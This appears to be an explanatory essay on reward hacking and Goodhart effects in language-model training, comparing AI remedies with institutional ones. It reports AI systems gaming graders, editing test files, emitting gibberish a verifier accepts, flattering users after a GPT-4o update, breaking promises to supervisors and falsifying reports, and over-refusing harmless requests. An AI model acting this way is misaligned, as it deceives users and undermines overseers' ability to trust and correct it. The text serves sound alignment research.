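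Ackermann and colleagues describe fresh comparisons and the KL penalty as two solutions to the same problem. The penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, while fresh comparisons make the reward model accurate on the responses the policy now gives. The penalty avoids the expense of collecting new comparisons, but it relies on the reward model being accurate on the starting policy's responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the comparisons used to train the reward model generally don't come from the starting policy, so the mismatch between those comparisons and the policy's responses can exist before policy training begins.

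Fresh comparisons still depend on human judgment. If the judges like confident wrong answers or flattery, asking them again will confirm the error. Each round also corrects only the exploits that have appeared so far, and the next round of training may produce others.

### Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

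Suppose that four reward models correctly give a bad response 1 point and a fifth gives it 9. Averaging the scores gives 2.6, which is still too high. Taking the lowest score gives 1, which is correct. Subtracting half the variance from the average, the penalty that worked best for Coste and colleagues, gives −2.5. But if all five models give the response 9 points, all three methods give it 9, because the scores have no variance to penalize and the lowest one is also wrong.

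Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a much larger reward model as the standard of true quality. In best-of-n selection, with n up to 12,500, using the lowest of the five scores or penalizing disagreement among the models prevented overoptimization. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and 70–75% higher in tests where they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Averaging the scores also helped, but it still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

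In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, and the policy performed significantly worse. The better reward signal therefore greatly reduced the penalty needed.

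Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, got less encouraging results than Coste and colleagues. They used comparisons made by people instead of labels from another model. To vary how much the reward models differed, they pretrained a language model five times from scratch and made five reward models from each version. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training. On a summarization task, 90% of the summaries chosen by the ensemble with different pretraining beat the untrained policy's, compared with 87.3% for the other ensemble and 85.3% for a single model.

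Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so people had shown no clear preference for them. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of getting numbers wrong.

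Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble of reward models captures uncertainty well for responses near the line between good and bad in its training data. But on responses far from that data, the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimization pushes the policy toward those responses. The models then agree, and a developer who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust them when they are most wrong.

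### How many judges is an ensemble worth?

Later work has made ensembles cheaper and measured their limits more precisely. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three separate output layers did about as well as three full models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent judges an ensemble is worth:

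J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

where J is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. With uncorrelated errors, four judges are worth four. In an audit of real models, four judges were worth only about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is rough because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another AI judge, whose own random errors look just like errors that all four share.

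They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives wordy answers 2 points too many, the scores are the same as if wordy answers really were 2 points better. To tell the difference, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a known answer or a careful human judgment. Shared errors also limit the use of disagreement to decide which responses people should judge next, because a response that every model scores too highly won't be flagged for checking. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

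In one test on school mathematics problems, a model wrote 32 answers to each problem and the judges picked one. Averaging the scores of five judges instead of using one judge raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, and no more complex method of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the model's attempts were correct, so the judges had few correct answers to choose from.

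### Removing known biases

A developer who knows that a reward model favours something irrelevant, such as length, can correct for it directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek did this for its R1 model. It collected 66,000 pairs of answers in which the better and worse answers were of similar length overall, so the reward model could not learn that longer was better. An AI judge compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, to cancel any preference for whichever came first. Even so, DeepSeek found that training for too long on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing better work.

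A newer approach tries to identify the parts of the reward that a policy exploits. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a model already trained on a reward. They train a second model to distinguish its responses from those of the model before reward training, which gives an estimate of what the training rewarded. They then split this estimate into many small contributions from recognisable features, such as restating a point or adding caveats. They classify features that contribute unusually heavily to known examples of reward hacking as exploitable, and the rest as sound. They retrain the model on the sound part of the reward alone, or on the sound part minus a multiple of the exploitable part.

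| Training method | True reward | Proxy score minus true reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Original reward with KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Original reward with length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| Sound part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Sound part minus exploitable part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The figures come from Beigi and colleagues. The first two columns are from a test with a known true reward, and the last is from a separate test of excessive caution. Removing the exploitable part raised the true reward about three times as much as the KL penalty did. But the comparison between the two remedies isn't clean, because the retraining on the sound part also used a KL penalty, and the table gives the ordinary penalty at only one strength.

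The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to remove. It can find the features behind a known problem, including features nobody had listed, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it is of limited use against hacking nobody expected.

### Written criteria and a few known answers

A developer can also write down what a good response should do and have an AI judge check each response against those criteria. This makes the goal clearer than asking only which answer is better, and it lets the developer weight correctness and brevity separately, but it doesn't make the judge any better at recognising a correct answer.

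Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a simple criterion, "Is the answer correct?" The model in training judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that it would answer "Yes". On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from known answers.

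With further training, accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and call it "the only logical conclusion", which led the judge to output "yes". Averaging the scores of four different judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned formulaic responses that most of the judges accepted.

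Showing the judge a few correct answers worked much better than adding three extra judges. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer on 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it slipped only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. Using the logarithm of the judge's probability as the reward may also help. If the judge is shown the right answer and puts the chance of "Yes" at one in a thousand, the reward is −6.9. Even at 1% of problems, such penalties lower the average reward by about as much as the model could raise it by increasing the judge's confidence on all the others from 93% to 100%.

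In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, though, policies used odd formatting to fool an AI judge that also had the correct answers. That judge was a smaller model that gave scores from 1 to 5, so the two results may differ because of the judges' ability or the form of the reward. In either case, a model that has the correct answer is less reliable than a program that compares two numbers.

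### Rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek used such programs to train R1's reasoning. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared that answer with the known one. For a programming problem, the system ran the model's code on test cases. Correct responses earned a reward, and using the required format earned a second one.

DeepSeek said it didn't use learned reward models here because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them to keep up would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The second reason also counts against fresh comparisons. When an early version called R1-Zero was trained with automatic checks, its score on AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

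DeepSeek's training schedule suggests that it trusted automatic checks much more than preference-based rewards. R1-Zero trained on automatic checks for 10,400 steps. The last stage of R1's training took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards to the final 400 because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Automatic checks still require careful design. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that it is hard to write rules that recognise every form of a correct answer. It therefore used a language model to rewrite the problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check easily. If the original answer was (3 + √5)/2, for example, the new problem would ask for the sum of its three integers, 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. The conversion loses some information, since a wrong answer of (2 +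 √6)/2 would also give 10.

DeepSeek tested its programming checks before using them. It had a model write candidate test cases, threw out those that correct programs failed, and kept ones that caught faulty programs. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. For writing, it concluded that a dependable automatic reward was hard to build.

### Why some recipes dropped the KL penalty

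*DAPO* removes the KL penalty entirely, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at great length, follows it. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason step by step has to move far from its starting point anyway. This shows that the penalty would hinder learning, but not that removing it is safe. *DAPO* addresses safety separately by using an automatic check instead of a reward model, because policies tend to hack reward models.

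*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that when the reward comes from a rule that compares answers, training does not need a penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, because the rule is as accurate on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy, and may improve the results.

DeepSeek did not go as far. It kept a very small penalty, with a weight of 0.001, for moving away from a reference policy, and it replaced that reference with the current model every 400 steps. This happened about 26 times over R1-Zero's full run, so the penalty limited how fast the model moved much more than how far it could go. *DAPO* also limited how fast the model could change. A word with a 1% chance of coming next could rise to about 1.28% in one round of training, and at that rate it could still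 become almost certain within 19 rounds.

### Did better checks really allow more pressure?

These recipes worked, but their success doesn't prove that dropping the penalty helped. *DAPO* reached 50% on AIME in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's method, which reached 47% on the same base model. But *DAPO* also made several other changes, and its breakdown of the improvement doesn't list the effect of removing the penalty separately.

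Ackermann and colleagues come closer to answering this question, since they trained the same two models with and without a penalty under two kinds of reward, an automatic check and an AI judge. Removing the penalty did no harm with the automatic check but made both models worse with the AI judge. So the better measure, the automatic check, made it safe to remove the penalty, at least for small models on school mathematics, as the model of gamed ratings would predict.

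Removing all restraint still reduced accuracy on the hardest questions. In a longer run on harder mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues grouped the questions by the model's initial accuracy on them. Between steps 250 and 1,000, unrestrained training raised accuracy on the easiest group from 87.0% to 87.9% but lowered it on the hardest from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, which steers training away from sharp peaks, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The researchers call the shift toward easy questions a form of reward hacking. It could also be a failure of training, because the check rewarded accuracy and the regularized model ended up more accurate overall (57.6% against 54.8%).

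### How models exploit automatic checks

A check becomes easier to exploit when part of it is a learned model. Developers have reason to use one because a fixed rule may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several such verifiers, using GPT-4o to judge 1,000 responses at each stage of training. One small model, trained to verify answers, had done very well on ordinary tests. After the policy had trained against it for about 450 rounds, its rewards began to rise well above GPT-4o's, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. Most of the exploits were single symbols or gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct answers. The policy found no such exploit in the rule-based verifier.

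Programming tests are easier to exploit than a comparison of two numbers, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. A model that can edit the test files may also change the tests instead of solving the problem, as models did in 2025 research cited by Beigi and colleagues. Hiding the tests and blocking the model from changing them would prevent such edits, but a faulty program could still pass by luck.

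Rare flaws matter because training involves so many attempts. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million responses. If a wrong response passed the check once in 100,000 attempts, a run of that size would reward it about 53 times even if it never became more common. But rewarding a response makes it more common, so the number could be far higher.

Policies can also neglect whatever the check leaves out. Ackermann and colleagues used two rewards, one for correctness and one for format, and found that an unrestrained model focused too much on format, which was easier to get right. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, since nothing in its reward discouraged that. DeepSeek later added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero's neglect of readability resembles the teacher who drills basic skills because nobody tests higher-order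 thinking, but DeepSeek could measure language mixing and decide that reducing it was worth the small loss in performance.

### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low average error on such data does not guarantee good behaviour after optimization. For example, if the reward model gives the one-in-a-million exploit 20 points instead of 0 and scores everything else perfectly, its average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.00002 points. After training with λ = 1, the policy gives the exploit 99.8% of the time, and the average error is almost 20 points.

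*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the gains from optimizing it carry over to the true reward. The paper uses this result to explain why ensembles help. But an error that looks negligible can still be too large, as the exploit shows, and the danger grows as the penalty gets weaker.

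The experiments support the objection. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on the summarization task. Yet two models with different pretraining ranked different summaries first out of 16 more than half the time. The verifier that accepted gibberish had also passed its ordinary tests.

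A test can also use the wrong kind of comparison. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Landesberg, which found that a judge's overall correlation with the correct labels greatly overstated how useful it was for choosing among four answers to the same prompt. A judge's scores can correlate highly with the labels because they track which prompts tend to get better answers, but this doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

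To test a reward model under optimization, a developer trains a policy against it, or uses it to pick the best of many outputs, and then has a more trusted judge check the results. This exposes the errors that optimization exploits, which a random sample would probably miss. It also lets the developer estimate how far training can go before quality falls.

Such a test has to run at least as long as the real training. The verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness* would have passed a test of 400 rounds, and the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw came long after accuracy had levelled off. A stronger policy might also find exploits that the test policy could not.

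The trusted judge must also be independent of the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and then with a language model not trained on them. The language model detected more reward hacking. In mathematics, answers can be checked against a known solution, but for open-ended questions there may be no judge to trust. Afrin and Shihab found that scores from two AI judges of different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where each judge tended to give higher scores to the answers that the other scored lower.

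## How well does each institutional remedy carry over to AI training?

Improving the measure carries over well, because a developer can rescore old responses and run the training again. Limiting how much one score counts also carries over, but the limits need a different design because gaming a score takes a model no effort. Using a measure only for feedback carries over worst, because developers read the evaluation and the model doesn't. Models may be becoming more like staff, who know what their employer counts. During one OpenAI training run, a model increasingly acted on what it believed its grader counted.

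Machine learning has long had remedies for overfitting, a problem similar to Goodhart effects. A model overfits when it learns the quirks of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Engineers can use more realistic examples, penalize extreme settings, add random noise, or stop training once results on a separate set of examples begin to fall. Institutions have rough equivalents. Driving tests on real roads use more realistic conditions, surprise inspections add noise, and short deadlines for grant applications limit how long applicants can polish them. But the funder has to guess the right deadline because it has no second measurement like the one engineers use to decide when to stop. Institutional remedies carry over to AI training just as unevenly.

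### Feedback without consequences

The closest AI equivalent to formative-only use is an evaluation that the developer keeps out of the reward. The developer uses the scores to find out what the model does badly, but does not directly train the model to raise them.

A lecturer who reads in an evaluation that the class couldn't follow the proofs can slow down next week. A model doesn't read its evaluation, so the developer has to make any improvement by changing the data or the reward and training again. The developer's incentives therefore matter as much as the model's.

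Keeping an evaluation out of the reward doesn't remove all of the pressure either. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, the developer is still selecting on the evaluation. As in the hiring example, if the versions differ in quality about as much as the evaluation is noisy, half of the top version's lead over the average is luck. This pressure is mild compared with thousands of training steps, but it grows if the developer adjusts the training after every result. The evaluation is then no longer really formative, even if the developer still calls it that.

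### Limits on how much one score counts

Capping the weight of student ratings discourages gaming because each rating point benefits a lecturer less, while gaming takes as much effort as before. Reward training has no equivalent of that effort. If flattery raises one part of the reward without lowering the others, training will favour it whether that part has a weight of 10% or 40%. Discouraging flattery therefore requires something else, and the usual candidate is the KL penalty.

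At λ = 1, cutting the reward's weight to a quarter would make the one-in-a-million exploit worth 5 points instead of 20, and the trained policy would almost never produce it. But the cut would also shrink reward differences that reflect real quality. Training multiplies the probability of a good response worth 4 points, relative to a response worth nothing, by about 55 at full weight but only 2.7 at a quarter of the weight.

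A threshold avoids that loss. Suppose the developer counts the score in full up to 5 points and ignores anything above that. The exploit is again worth 5, and the good response keeps all 4 of its points. This works only if the developer knows roughly how high a response can score without exploiting the metric, and an exploit that earns 4 points will still get full credit. Like combining scores, a threshold changes the total reward as well as the pressure on the capped score.

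A later step can also magnify a small weight. A hospital does this to Medicare's tiny incentive on pain if it ties a larger share of its doctors' pay to the same scores. Something similar can happen in GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used for R1, which compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct and four of them earn a formatting bonus of 0.1. The eight rewards then differ only in the bonus, which after the division counts as much as a full point for correctness would if four responses were right and four were wrong. A developer who sets a weight of 0.1 may therefore put far more pressure on formatting than intended.

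### Revised surveys and retrained reward models

Retraining a reward model is the same kind of remedy as rewriting a survey, but the developer's job is easier. When the National Student Survey introduced new questions, its results could no longer be compared with those from earlier years. A developer, however, can run a new reward model on last year's responses and see exactly which scores have changed.

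Saved copies of the model also let AI developers avoid the problem schools face in deciding when to add audit questions to a test. A developer can wait until an exploit appears, write a test for it, and get a baseline by giving that test to a copy of the model saved before training.

Finding out what people would value on reflection is no easier in AI training than in institutions. A reward model retrained on users' approval will still reward whatever wins approval, whether or not users would value it on reflection, just as course ratings rise when students are given cookies.

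### Custom and the reference policy

Professional custom works a little like the KL penalty, in that both discourage departures from existing behaviour. For example, a lecturer needs a good reason to stop marking the way the department always has.

A department could also create such a penalty deliberately, by making instructors justify any large departure from their past grades. Suppose half the grades in a course have been As. Under the KL formula, the penalty is 0.02 nats for moving to 60% As and 0.37 nats for moving to 90%, so a move four times as large is penalized about 18 times as much. A rule with that shape would penalize small adjustments lightly and large increases in As heavily.

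Ordinary custom is much less dependable than a reference policy. A developer can set λ to any value, but nobody can set the strength of a habit or even measure it well in advance. In Scottish general practices, recorded scores fell once the payments ended, even though a review had judged the habits firmly embedded. Custom also drifts. On the online labour market, five stars became the normal rating, so an employer who followed custom inflated ratings as much as everyone else. A reference policy stays fixed unless the developer replaces it, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps.

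Both kinds of restraint protect whatever was there before. If the starting model already flatters people, a penalty for diverging from that model will help to preserve the flattery.

### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

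OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Like a student rating, this signal measures satisfaction, and it has the same weakness, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

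OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented ones can show how a modest change in weight could change which answer wins. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points below an honest one on the primary signal and 6 points above it on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the reward, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. At 30%, it wins by 0.4. If a threshold ignored any thumbs advantage beyond 2 points, the honest answer would still win at 30%, by 0.8 points.

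Adding a signal changed the measure, because the same answer received a different total reward. It also reduced the pressure on the primary signal, which did harm in this case. Shifting weight from one score to others helps only if the others are no worse.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which training had just rewarded, so relying on them was a bit like confirming Kentucky's gains with another Kentucky test. None of the checks required for release tested specifically for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it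 later called wrong.

OpenAI still considers user feedback useful despite the failure, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals the company was watching when it noticed the problem.

| OpenAI's response | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | The model, but neither the measure nor its weight |
| Rewrite the standing instructions | The model's conduct directly |
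| Weight long-term satisfaction heavily | The measure, and with it the relative weight of immediate reactions |
| Test for sycophancy before release | The measure used to decide on release |
| Let behaviour problems and testers' doubts block a release | How much existing judgments count |

OpenAI made the promise about long-term satisfaction in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement announces a cap on the thumbs signal. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than a click, but people can stay satisfied for months while being misled.

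The sycophancy test is closer to the check that worked in Kentucky, where a separate exam revealed the inflation. It will stay useful only if the developer does not train on it. Because a bad result can now stop a release, OpenAI's staff have a reason to want good ones. If they adjust the model until it passes, they may remove the sycophancy or only the kinds the test detects.

### Does a model know what counts?

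The lecturer who sent cash to the class chat knew that ratings mattered. Ordinary reward training can produce the same result without any such knowledge, and without the users or the model intending it. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and that users approve of 60% of those and 50% of the rest. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%, the flattering share rises to 23% after one round and 61% after ten.

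*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such side effects with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

covariance of the trait with success / average success

which in the example is 0.016/0.52, or the same 3 percentage points. The experiments began with a toy policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany good actions spread even though the reward took no account of it, and a trait that accompanied bad ones declined. A trait that none of the actions showed could not spread at all. Language models can find loopholes in a similar way. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models in four games with built-in flaws, including a chance to tamper with the reward, and the models often learned to exploit them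 without any instruction to do so.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for something closer to the lecturer's knowledge. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (whatever process scores its output) rewards. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves as the developers want whenever the grader rewards that behaviour. The researchers therefore had to create cases where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

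Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers implying, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether a program works, so a difference in which marks the two copies use shows whose preference the model followed. Centra used a similar method when he told half of each class that their ratings would count toward promotion. But Højmark and colleagues couldn't just tell the model about the preferences, because it might have disbelieved the claim or recognised a test.

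On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gap changed much less over the run. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

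Believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed the late version's behaviour, since it had broken the promise about as often before it was given any documents. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty, the rate fell to 9%. This may be good news, since developers want models to respond when honesty is rewarded, but the honesty then depends on the model believing that a grader is watching and cares about honesty.

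The method also worked as expected on models with known habits. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained two models that cheated on coding tests by editing the test files. On one measure of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

Still, the evidence for a trend over training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project that tried to replicate the study on the open model Olmo 3, did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the model and its training. Olmo 3 may also not have adopted the invented beliefs, which Højmark and colleagues warn can look the same as a true absence of reward-seeking.

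### Why seeking reward might spread

The forum post *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation in a simple mathematical model. An AI system can earn reward by using skills specific to each task or by reasoning about what the grader wants. Suppose that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that practicing it on one task helps on others at least as much as practicing task-specific skills does. Then adding more varied tasks makes reasoning about the grader more likely to prevail, even if it is rare at first. The post does not test this prediction, and its model unrealistically assumes that task-specific skills do not help a system that also reasons about the grader.

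Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several kinds of reward training. If it holds up in large training runs, developers could measure which part of their training encourages reward-seeking rather than rely on argument.

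Rotating a rating formula makes it harder for lecturers to target, but the prediction about varied tasks suggests that rotating graders might have the opposite effect and train the model to work out which grader it faces. Rotation should be safer if nothing in the task reveals the grader.

These studies make models look more like staff, but a difference remains. If a model's behavior depends on what it predicts will be graded, it may act as if an evaluation kept out of training counted, so that evaluation is no longer free of pressure. Headteachers have the same problem when they observe a lesson that the teacher has prepared for them. Better measurement in training may not fix this, since a model that correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward scores as well as one that aims to do the task well. But the lecturer already had his motives when he took the job, whereas o3 became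 more sensitive to its grader during training, which gives the developer a chance to notice the change as it happens.

### Trying again

Reversing a decision can be faster and more complete in AI training than in an institution. Wales took ten years to reverse its decision on school league tables, while OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. OpenAI also got back exactly the model it had before, whereas teachers will remember what they learned under a new rule even after their school brings back the old one.

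Developers can also make cleaner comparisons than institutions can. The Scottish study had to use England as a stand-in for a Scotland that kept the payments, whereas Ackermann and colleagues could train the same starting model with and without a KL penalty. Højmark and colleagues gave identical copies of a model opposite beliefs about what was wanted of it, at four stages of training, which no employer could do with a worker.

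This advantage depends on how good the measurements are. OpenAI had tested its changes one at a time, including at least three that it names (user feedback, memory and fresher data), and each had looked beneficial. Testing these three separately takes four versions of the model, including one with no changes. Testing every combination takes eight, and ten changes would take 1,024. Even if OpenAI had tested every combination, all the versions could have passed, because no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not reported how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal.

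### What restraint costs

Removing an incentive can lead staff to do less of the work they were already doing, as the withdrawal of payments in Scotland probably did. Restraint in AI training is usually safer. A very strong KL penalty leaves the developer with roughly the starting model, so the developer forgoes the improvement that training would have brought, as happened with the ordinary penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes simulation. A developer can therefore start with strong restraint and loosen it, but an employer who starts by removing incentives may not regain all of the lost effort.

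A developer that trains more cautiously than its rivals may still end up with a weaker product, much as a small college that underuses test scores ends up with weaker students. The commitment problem is also worse in AI training. A company might resolve to give users' clicks little weight, but every A/B test in which people prefer the more agreeable model gives it a reason to raise that weight. The April update was released on the basis of such a test. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as leading developers continue to scale up reinforcement learning.

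Competition gives developers more reason to adopt better measures than to optimize less, as long as customers can see the benefit. Automatic checks made models better at mathematics and programming, so developers had a commercial reason to adopt them. But a measure that catches flattery may make a model less pleasant to use at first, and a developer who adopts it has to hope that users will come to value a model that flatters them less.
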